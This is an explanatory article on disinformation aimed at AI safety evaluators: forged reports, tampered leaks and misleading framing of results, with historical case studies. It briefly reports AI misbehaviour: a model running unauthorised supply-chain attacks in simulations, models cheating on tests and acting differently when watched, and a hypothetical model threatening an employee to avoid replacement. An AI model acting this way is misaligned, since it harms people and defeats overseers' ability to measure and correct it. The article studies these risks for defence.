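# Disinformation Aimed at AI Evaluators and Safety Institutes

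## Who tests AI systems and how their findings reach the public

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or reviews a developer's safety claims. Some evaluators are government bodies, usually called safety institutes. Others are nonprofits, and a few are companies. Testing the most advanced models takes scarce skills and access that only the developer can grant, so ministers, journalists and the AI companies themselves rely on the findings of a handful of groups.

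Disinformation aimed at evaluators exploits that reliance. Someone might forge a test result, edit a stolen report, invent an incident or smear the people who do the testing, to hide a real danger or to make people believe in one that does not exist. How well this could work depends on who the evaluators are and how many people handle a finding before it reaches legislators or newspaper readers.

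### The evaluators in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the larger of the two government bodies that matter most here. AISI says it has £66 million a year, staff from the national security community and the prime minister's office, and access to leading models before their release. Much of its influence is out of public view. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign governments.

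The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some agencies still do not comply, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The website of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has documents under both the old and new names, so the name at the top of a page does not reliably show whether the page is genuine.

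CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* covers the most recent ones, along with older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that the centre has renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's official duties, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Because the centre both measures and promotes American products, it is easy to criticise, however good its measurements are.

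The US centre is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, by early December NIST was listing several items under the centre's new name, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. CAISSI staff have also begun answering informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and standing.

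METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known evaluator outside government, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses free computing credits from the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes fifteen model evaluations. METR carried out twelve of them in partnership with a developer and the other three, all of Chinese models, alone.

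METR is also part of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent testing, in December 2025. In September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed.

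The big change of autumn 2026 was "embedding", which means letting outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of its own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that outsiders have mostly tested the finished model shortly before release, while some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team such access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell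 short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### The path of a finding

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target trusts.) The finding is typical in that it is short and alarming but has an important qualification, in this case that the attacks happened in simulations.

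An evaluator's findings depend on its access to the AI system. With the shallowest access, an evaluator uses a released model as any customer would. Access was much deeper in the pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models and the raw "chains of thought", the working text that a model produces on its way to an answer. False material could enter the process in two ways. A developer could hand over doctored records, which an evaluator with shallow access would struggle to notice, or an intruder could steal genuine papers from the evaluator and alter them to produce a convincing leak. Deeper access makes it harder to pass off doctored records, but it also gives evaluators more information worth stealing. In GovAI's *Embedded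 Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues argue that this need not make theft a greater risk, because embedded assessments allow deeper access under stronger security controls.

Most problems during the test itself involve no human deceiver. Models sometimes cheat on the tasks, a problem CAISI has covered in a research post, and they may behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. The evaluator then reports a wrong or misleading number in good faith.

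The developer usually gets to read the draft before publication, on terms that vary. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed only some wording and a point of method. Under the newer embedded arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, as the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact, and METR can say when it has done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic made redactions, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from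 it.

Companies have a real reason for such cuts. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. The Forum's letter also allows redaction, but only for a limited time and to protect a short list of interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. Whatever the rules, a redaction can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true. It also reveals that a hidden passage exists, so anyone can claim to have found it.

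Once a finding is published, anybody can copy, crop or imitate it, and far more people will see it in somebody else's summary than on the institute's own site. The AISI result looks easy to distort at this stage. Without its last two words, the title "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" reports real attacks on real targets, entirely in AISI's own words. A hurried sub-editor could cut those words by accident or a propagandist could cut them on purpose, and the headline would be the same. A commentator can just as easily distort the result the other way, by saying that AISI found nothing because the attacks happened only in simulations.

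In the last step, findings reach policymakers. On 30 September, two days after the AISI result appeared, METR's president Chris Painter submitted written testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate, and METR lists the testimony among its publications. CAISSI's tests play a part in the administration's framework for examining frontier systems before deployment. Officials at this stage read a line in a briefing, several steps removed from the people who ran the test, and may lack the time or clearance to check the original. A forgery introduced here needs to convince only one office, not the public.

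### Lies, mistakes and hostile critics

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread by someone who knows that it is, while misinformation is such material spread without intent to deceive. The same forged screenshot can be disinformation when its maker posts it and misinformation when others share it believing it is real.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or policy while hiding who is behind it. It need not involve false statements. For example, a government would be running one if it paid writers to repeat accurate criticisms of AISI under invented names, because readers would misjudge who was speaking and why.

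Honest error, unlike disinformation, comes from a mistake in the work itself, such as a faulty test or a misread log, and the person responsible corrects it on finding out. If others keep repeating the wrong figure, it becomes misinformation, though nobody has lied. Experts can also disagree without either side deceiving anyone. METR and Anthropic, for example, looked at much of the same evidence about Anthropic's July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

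A nervous institute is most likely to misclassify criticism that is hostile but fair. Bak-Coleman's posts, for example, accuse the Forum's members of manufacturing the appearance of independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for loopholes in AEF-1, such as an employment check that misses pending job offers. The tone is scathing, but the author signs the posts, links to the sources and asks readers to report mistakes, and anyone can check the argument against the published standard. Some of the sharpest attacks come from people who share the evaluators' worries. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues from inside the AI safety community that evaluations have ended up helping the AI companies. An institute that calls such criticism disinformation makes a false claim about its critics and will be less credible when it needs to warn about actual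 disinformation.

Investigators can sort most cases by asking whether the person knew the material was false and whether they hid who they were. The second question is often easier to answer, so investigators tend to examine the accounts and the money before the claims.

Investigators also need a way to measure how far an operation got. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, has six categories. In the first, an operation stays on one platform and inside one community. In the second, it reaches either several platforms or several communities, and in the third, it reaches both. In the fourth, mainstream media have picked up the story, and in the fifth, celebrities or other prominent figures have amplified it. The sixth covers operations that prompt a policy response or other concrete action, or that carry a call for violence. The scale tracks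 reach and consequences but doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. It is also awkward to apply to a forged briefing, because a document that only one minister saw could belong in category six if it prompted a policy response.

### Two aims, and who might have them

An attacker may want people to disbelieve a true warning. To do this, they can forge a finding that a dangerous model is safe, or persuade the public that the evaluator is corrupt or incompetent, which also undermines every later warning. Alternatively, the attacker may want people to believe a false warning, so that a government bans, delays or seizes something it should have left alone. Even when this second kind of attack fails, it can lead people to disbelieve true warnings. If a forged AISI warning fools the press for two days, people will be more sceptical of the next genuine one.

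CAISI has published assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. A rival government that disliked such assessments would gain if the world saw CAISI as existing to sell American technology. It might also welcome a false alarm that led Washington to hold back a leading American model.

A company's motive is simpler, since it benefits from doubt about bad results for its own products and alarm about a competitor's. Companies probably have the least need to forge anything, though, because they can lawfully redact, decline access or choose a friendlier evaluator, and being exposed as forgers would seriously harm them. The interests of political groups and activists depend on their cause. Opponents of regulation can use the idea that evaluators are alarmists, and campaigners for a halt to AI development can use a frightening result. Some people in either camp might persuade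 themselves that a fake only illustrates what they already believe.

Market speculators are unusual because they do not need a false claim to be believed for long. Someone who has bet on a fall in an AI company's shares needs investors to believe a false warning for perhaps an hour, and can still profit if the evaluator denies it after that.

### What the public record contains

All of this is inferred from motive, which is weak evidence that anyone has acted. As of early December 2026, there is no well-known public case of a state forging a safety institute's result. An obscure case could have escaped notice, and a successful forgery would not be on record as one.

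The closest thing to an attack on an evaluator is a pair of security incidents at METR. In March 2026, outsiders stole a METR access key for publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and treated both incidents as near misses. The first looks like ordinary theft of computing time. The second is more relevant to disinformation, because someone would need internal papers to produce an altered leak, but METR's account contains no sign that anyone planned to forge or publish anything.

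The absence of a case is less reassuring than it sounds, because there has been little time for anyone to try. METR's list of evaluations goes back only to March 2023, and employee-like access is a few months old. Most of the evidence about how such attacks work comes from fields where expert findings have been contested for longer, including vaccines, chemical weapons inspection and climate science, all of which have had forgeries and smear campaigns.

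## Forged documents and altered leaks

Leaks usually arrive with nothing to show where they came from. People who leak genuine documents crop pages, photograph screens and withhold their names to avoid being identified. Forgers do the same things for a different reason, so a blurry image and a nervous source are almost no help to a journalist judging whether a leaked AI safety report is genuine.

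An organisation named on a forged document can call it a fake, but a guilty organisation would say the same about a real one. Proving the forgery often means releasing the original document, which the organisation may have promised a company or the police to keep private. If the forgery describes a test that never happened, no original exists. AISI, for instance, does much of its work out of public view, so outsiders have no full list of its tests to check a supposed secret finding against.

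Forgers used to give themselves away with clumsy official prose or wrong names and dates, as in the forged papers about uranium from Niger that contributed to the case for invading Iraq. A long technical document also took so much work that few people would produce one as a hoax. Language models have removed much of this protection, because anyone can now use them to produce fluent official prose, with charts and equations, in a language they do not speak. Digital signatures and hashes let readers check a file against what its issuer released, but they help little with supposed leaks, because a genuine document that was never meant for release may also lack a signature.

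### Wholly forged papers

In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark", after an invented woman called Mia Clark. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of this material appeared online, and that at least some of the claims became prominent enough for fact-checkers to examine and officials to deny.

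The best-described forgeries in the operation were official orders that the operators sent directly to the people meant to obey them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers one from Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's regional education office and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

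BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reports that the forged instructions told schools in Peru to hold 10- to 15-minute events for an invented national day of cultural and linguistic diversity. The fraud came to light only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. In Ecuador, similar forged instructions led some schools to hold a ceremonial pledge of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. The regional press treated it as a scandal, and the education minister condemned it.

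A forged order can succeed where a forged leak would fail, because it only has to get past whoever handles it, and that person has no reason to call an expert. A head teacher, for example, will probably just follow a dull instruction that appears to come from the education office. According to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026), Chinese operators used forged US county court papers to try to get social media companies to take down dissidents' accounts.

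Someone could forge a notice from a safety institute in the same way. The big AI companies know people at CAISI and could call them to check, but a state legislator's office or a foreign ministry might not, and after the centre's recent name changes an unfamiliar letterhead would not look suspicious. A safety institute would also find it harder to respond than Peru's education ministry, which could simply warn schools that the order was false. If AISI denied one supposed secret finding, journalists would ask about the next one, and refusing to comment would look like confirmation. Organisations with secrets often avoid this problem by commenting on nothing, which leaves forgeries unanswered.

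It is uncertain how far Dark Clark succeeded. OpenAI placed it in category five of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They even asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could claim as their own work. The press stories and the ministries' responses are good evidence because anyone can check them. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation*, Lautman (2026) mentions photographs that some Peruvian schools supposedly sent back, but these are much weaker evidence because they are known only from the operators' own reports.

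The boasting also makes it harder to say who was responsible. OpenAI found signs of a link to Politology, a Russian network that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. One sign was that the operators claimed stunts already linked to Politology, such as an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But the operators habitually claimed other people's work and may have done so here too. BlackSeaNews reported as fact that Politology was responsible, while OpenAI did not.

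AI's part in the operation was modest. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign material. It concluded that Dark Clark and an Iranian campaign exposed alongside it "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and it can see only what people do with its own products. Still, people could send fake emails from an education office long before ChatGPT existed, and a language model mainly helps a Russian speaker write them in natural Spanish.

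AI played a much larger part in a food delivery hoax in January 2026. A Reddit user called Trowaway_whistleblow, posing as a software engineer about to quit, accused an unnamed delivery company of cheating its customers and drivers. The worst accusation was that the company gave each driver a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from drivers who seemed willing to accept bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X received more than 36 million views.

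Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* recounts how the newsletter's founder, Casey Newton, tried to verify the story. Newton contacted the supposed whistleblower, who replied nine minutes later and, when asked for proof of identity, sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning the hoaxer sent an 18-page paper, watermarked "Confidential" and supposedly written by a group inside Uber, with charts, diagrams and formulas for the AI system behind the desperation score. Newton believed it at first because it looked like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

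Several things then made Newton suspicious. The paper backed up every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones unrelated to the system it was supposed to describe, and near the end it proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying. The hoaxer made spelling mistakes that were absent from the original post, pressed Newton for a publication date and claimed that other reporters had the paper too. The last claim was apparently true. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes another journalist who had exchanged messages with the hoaxer and said the paper had gone to several reporters.

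Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the paper, but the hoaxer could not provide one. Newton then uploaded the picture of the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect the invisible watermark Google puts in its AI-generated images. The check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a real name and a LinkedIn profile, the hoaxer said goodbye and deleted their account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ridesharing company also read the paper and pointed out several mistakes. The engineer explained that companies write up their experiments in narrow documents and do not put sinister plans for exploiting people and dodging regulators in writing.

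The watermark check worked because the hoaxer happened to use Google's tool, and it would have found nothing on a badge from a program that adds no such watermark. Asking for a name and a second source would have worked either way. But these checks take time, and Newton could once save some of it by assuming that nobody would write 18 technical pages just to trick a reporter. Newton estimates that an AI system can now produce such a paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now send reporters enough credible-looking evidence to keep them from real leads, a tactic that Russian influence operations also use.

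A fake evaluation report would be harder to catch than the Uber paper. The engineer's best argument against the Uber paper was that companies don't write down their worst secrets, but evaluators are supposed to write down alarming things about AI models. A forged finding that a new model had tried to deceive its developers would look much like the reports that METR and AISI publish, and a forger could copy the layout and style of those reports. A reporter could ask a specialist to read it, but many of the people who know enough to spot the errors work for evaluators or AI companies, so readers may not regard them as neutral.

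The hoax also put pressure on companies it had not named. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, publicly denounced the alleged practices before Platformer exposed the fraud. In Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, who runs the company's corporate affairs, said that when people were talking about the industry or a platform like DoorDash, the company wanted them to know that the post was not about it. Uber Eats also issued a denial. Because there are so few AI evaluators, an anonymous post about "a leading AI evaluator" would force all of them to deny the story, and the slowest to respond would look guilty.

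### Altered leaks

In an altered leak, someone steals genuine papers and releases them mixed with forged or edited ones. The genuine papers make the false ones much more convincing, because readers who check a few files find that they are real and tend to trust the rest. The victim has to admit to the theft and so can't dismiss the whole release as a fabrication. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, said in a press release from the university's Munk School that such leaks "plant fakes in a forest of facts". According to Platformer, Russian military intelligence used the method against Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, releasing real and false emails together two days before the final vote.

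The attack on the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, is the case most like an attack on an AI evaluator. Companies give the EMA confidential data, and its experts judge whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to approve, which is roughly what people hope safety institutes will do for AI.

In early December 2020, while the EMA was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines, intruders broke into its systems. The agency disclosed the attack that month and opened an investigation with the police. Security Affairs' *EMA* quotes a joint statement in which Pfizer and BioNTech said that the intruders had accessed documents from their vaccine's regulatory submission on an EMA server. At this point the attack looked like ordinary espionage. The assessments continued, and by early January the EU had authorised two vaccines.

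On 11 January 2021 the Italian cybersecurity firm Yarix said it had found 50 files about the authorisation and marketing of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on the dark web, according to FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*. By the next day the EMA had confirmed that some of the stolen documents were online, as Oakes (2021) reported in *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack*.

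The leaked material included internal emails from November about how the EMA was evaluating the vaccines. On 15 January (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*), the agency announced that the perpetrators had manipulated some of them before publication "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

The announcement did not identify the manipulated emails or explain what was wrong with them, and the agency promised more information only as far as its duty to the investigation allowed. Someone reading a worrying EMA email that week therefore knew that some of the emails were unreliable, but not whether that one was. People could dismiss or believe the whole collection depending on whether they trusted the agency. The EMA's best answer was to point to its full scientific assessments of the vaccines, which were already public and which readers could examine without knowing whether any particular email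 was real.

Later that month the EMA said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined material from different users, taken screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. On this account, the deception lay mostly in how the material was selected and arranged. That is difficult to refute because any single email will match the EMA's records when checked against its servers.

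Researchers can examine an altered leak much more closely when the victim agrees to share the original. Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2017) did this in *Tainted Leaks*, a Citizen Lab report on documents stolen from David Satter, an American journalist and critic of the Kremlin. In October 2016 Satter received an email that imitated a Google security warning, and typed his password into a fake sign-in page. About two weeks later CyberBerkut, which describes itself as a group of pro-Russian hacktivists, posted several of his documents on its blog.

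Hulcoop and colleagues found no changes in most of these documents but extensive changes in one. The original was a report by Satter about a project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government, and it listed 14 articles the project had published. The version on the blog listed 24. Someone had added ten articles from other publications, mainly about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin, and repeatedly inserted the name of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. They had also removed or changed mentions of Radio Liberty and adjusted dates to fit the longer list. These changes made a report on one broadcaster's work look like evidence of a secret American programme that paid Russian journalists and activists to attack their government.

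Almost all the added articles were real, but the claim that Satter's project had paid for them was false. A careful reporter could have looked up the articles, found them and become more confident in the document. The forgers posted the document as screen captures, which lack the hidden editing data that a word-processor file might contain. Russian state media took up the story, and the news agency RIA Novosti cited the document as evidence of more than 20 reports intended to discredit the president.

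The report also covers an earlier theft from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network founded by George Soros, which is one of the Citizen Lab's funders. In November 2015, CyberBerkut published some of the stolen papers with changes that made the foundations appear to fund Navalny's anti-corruption foundation. The forgers carelessly typed a sum of money where the approval date should have been in a budget, and left "an" in front of "news sites" in a strategy paper. A language model would probably have caught the second mistake. The changes became obvious in 2016, when another website, DC Leaks, released unaltered copies of the same papers and the magazine *Foreign Policy* compared the two sets. Hulcoop and colleagues later confirmed the magazine's findings using originals from the foundations.

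The Citizen Lab published its comparison of Satter's report seven months after the leak, and *Foreign Policy* published its comparison of the Open Society papers about nine months after CyberBerkut released them. In both cases the proof depended on someone producing a genuine copy. Satter and the foundations were free to do that, but an evaluator often would not be. If someone stole an unpublished METR report and changed one success rate from 4% to 40%, there would be no bad grammar or invented source to expose the change. METR could say the figure was wrong, but proving it might require releasing a document that belonged partly to an AI company.

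### Genuine emails out of context

Leaked documents can sometimes be used to mislead without being altered. In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone released more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, one of the main centres for studying past temperatures. The emails were genuine, and critics of climate science searched them for phrases that sounded like confessions.

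The most famous came from a 1999 email in which the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Jones was writing about tree rings, which researchers use to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. For some northern forests the method stops working after about 1960, when the rings suggest cooling although thermometers show warming. Jones was preparing a chart for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization publication, and used thermometer readings in place of the tree-ring data for the later years. Scientists had already discussed the problem with the tree rings in published papers. Many people took the email to mean that temperatures were falling and that scientists were covering it up, although 1998 had been the warmest year on record at the time.

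Several inquiries followed in 2010. A House of Commons committee concluded that the emails gave no reason to doubt the scientific consensus on global warming, though it criticised how the university had handled requests for data. A panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh found no deliberate malpractice but suggested that the unit work more closely with statisticians. The longest inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, found that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt. It also found that they had repeatedly failed to be open enough, and that the 1999 chart was misleading because it carried no explanation of how Jones had combined the data. In the United States, Pennsylvania State University cleared its climate scientist Michael Mann, whose work the "trick" referred to, of research misconduct.

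The critics were therefore wrong about the main accusation and partly right about some smaller ones, which made the affair much harder to answer than a forgery. The EMA could warn people that its leaked emails were unreliable, but the University of East Anglia had to admit that Jones had written those words and then explain the tree-ring science to people who had already heard the quotation. The Russell inquiry reported in July 2010, eight months after the leak.

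Leaked messages between AI evaluators could be edited to mislead. If an employee tells a colleague that a result "looks terrifying but is probably a bug", someone could quote only "looks terrifying". Records of real disagreements would be just as easy to misuse. When METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, they published their reasons, but the drafts and messages behind such a judgement would contain doubts, jokes and abandoned conclusions. A hostile reader could use them to argue that the evaluators had hidden a danger or exaggerated one.

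### What thieves could have taken from METR

Evaluators' exposure to altered leaks depends partly on what they store and how well they protect it. In a pilot with four leading developers, METR had access to internal models and private information, such as how the companies use those models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

In its account of the year's two security incidents, METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. The first is what it has already published. The second is unpublished results and transcripts from public models. The third is results and transcripts from private models, including their hidden chains of thought. The fourth is companies' most closely held information, such as how they train their models, when they plan to release them and what has gone wrong internally.

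A forger could learn a lot from the first category without stealing anything, because METR publishes real transcripts of its tests. The third category would be more valuable. Genuine hidden reasoning from an unreleased model would be striking, and the model's developer would recognise it as real, which would make a few invented passages much more believable. Records of internal incidents, from the last category, could similarly make an invented, worse incident more believable.

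The March 2026 incident did not come close to exposing that material. A researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its access key and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR thinks the attacker was looking for keys to AI models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing that heavy traffic and strange error messages seemed normal.

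In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through its public transcript website, and a bug meant that an outsider could have read unpublished data. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but it also held some transcripts from the third category by mistake.

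An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had briefly tried the same entry point. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and argues that they would also have had to find the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing any error messages. The argument is good, though it rests partly on what is missing from METR's records. METR had switched the service off when it received the tip and turned it back on a few days later without noticing the bug, but the hackers did not try that entry point again.

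The hackers in May seem to have been after money. Such thieves might sell stolen papers to someone with political aims, though there is no evidence that these hackers planned to. In the second incident, an ordinary mistake left private transcripts at a leading evaluator accessible from the public internet for a time.

METR has acknowledged that some sensitive transcripts were accessible in principle in May 2026. A forger could now publish an invented transcript and say it came from the exposed database, and METR's own account would make the claim plausible. METR was still right to disclose the exposure, because if it had come out later, people would have had good reason to distrust METR's denials. METR has since increased its logging of database queries, which should help it say with more confidence what an intruder did and did not copy.

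An evaluator has an advantage over Satter when it runs tests on a developer's systems, because the developer may hold its own records and both organisations could compare a leaked transcript with the original. But they would need to agree on what to reveal, and the transcript might have embarrassed the developer. METR showed its account of the security incidents to several AI companies before publishing it and made small wording changes at their suggestion. Such a review does no harm when the post appears months after the events, but if a forged transcript were already spreading and reporters were asking for comment, it could delay METR's denial past the hours when it would do the most good.

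## Distorting real results

People can mislead others with an evaluator's findings, without forging or stealing anything, by leaving out the conditions of the test. For example, they could cut "in simulations" from AISI's headline about GPT-6 Astra, or omit how the testers set up the model and how many times they ran it.

### One result, two headlines

Suppose a safety institute lets a model run the email system of a simulated company. The testers switch off the safeguards that customers would normally get, such as filters that block harmful actions, to see how the model behaves without them. In three of 100 runs, the model threatens an imaginary employee who plans to replace it.

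The measured rate is 3%, but 100 runs are too few to determine the true rate precisely. The Wilson formula, a common method, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 8.5%. If many institutes ran tests like this and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the difference between a simulated office and a real one or for the testers' choice of a situation likely to provoke bad behaviour.

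A campaigner could turn this result into "AI attacks people", which omits that the victims were imaginary, the safeguards were off and the model made no threats in 97 of the 100 runs. The developer could turn it into "97% safe", which implies a rating of the whole model, although the institute measured only one kind of misbehaviour in one situation. Even in that situation, if the true rate of threats is 3%, someone who runs the same job 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

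Restating the figure won't correct either headline, because the campaigner and the developer both quoted it accurately. The institute has to explain what the safeguards do and why it turned them off, which takes a paragraph that most people who saw the headlines will never read.

Comparisons between tests are also easy to abuse. A model whose true rate of misbehavior stays at 3% would misbehave six or more times in about 8% of 100-run tests, and no more than once in about 19%. By repeating the test until they got the result they wanted, a critic could report that the model had become twice as dangerous, or the developer could report that it had fixed most of the problem, even though the model had not changed.

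### The Salisbury control sample

Chemical weapons inspectors faced this kind of distortion in 2018. In March that year, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter Yulia. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* recounts Britain's allegation that the attackers smeared Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, on Skripal's door handle.

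The British government's laboratory at Porton Down had identified the poison as Novichok, and Britain asked for an independent check from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that polices the ban on such weapons. An OPCW team collected samples, and four OPCW-approved laboratories analysed them. On 12 April the OPCW sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all its other member states.

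Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that Moscow had confidential findings from the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, which belongs to the OPCW's network. RFE/RL reported that Lavrov cited a laboratory document dated 27 March and said the samples contained BZ, a chemical that temporarily incapacitates people. He added that BZ could be in the arsenals of the United States and Britain, and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever developed it. Intel Today's *Salisbury Incident* (2018) quotes him justifying the disclosure by saying that it concerned "questions of life and death". Listeners could easily conclude that a NATO country had carried out the poisoning and that the OPCW had hidden the evidence.

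The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, responded on 18 April. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), two laboratories had reported 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ. But the OPCW had put the 3Q there itself, in a control sample sent out to check whether the laboratories would find a chemical it knew was present. Detecting 3Q was therefore a sign that the laboratories were working properly. The chemical had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW Team in Salisbury".

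Lavrov's claim thus contained a true finding, but he went beyond it by mentioning BZ itself as well as its precursor. The OPCW said that the laboratories had found no other chemical. Near the end of the speech, Lavrov acknowledged that the Swiss experts had also found Novichok, as Tsoy pointed out in an article for The Insider. Lavrov may not have known about the control sample, but his ministry at least had a chance to check. Russia had been sent the OPCW's report before the speech, and Üzümcü said that the report covered the 3Q finding.

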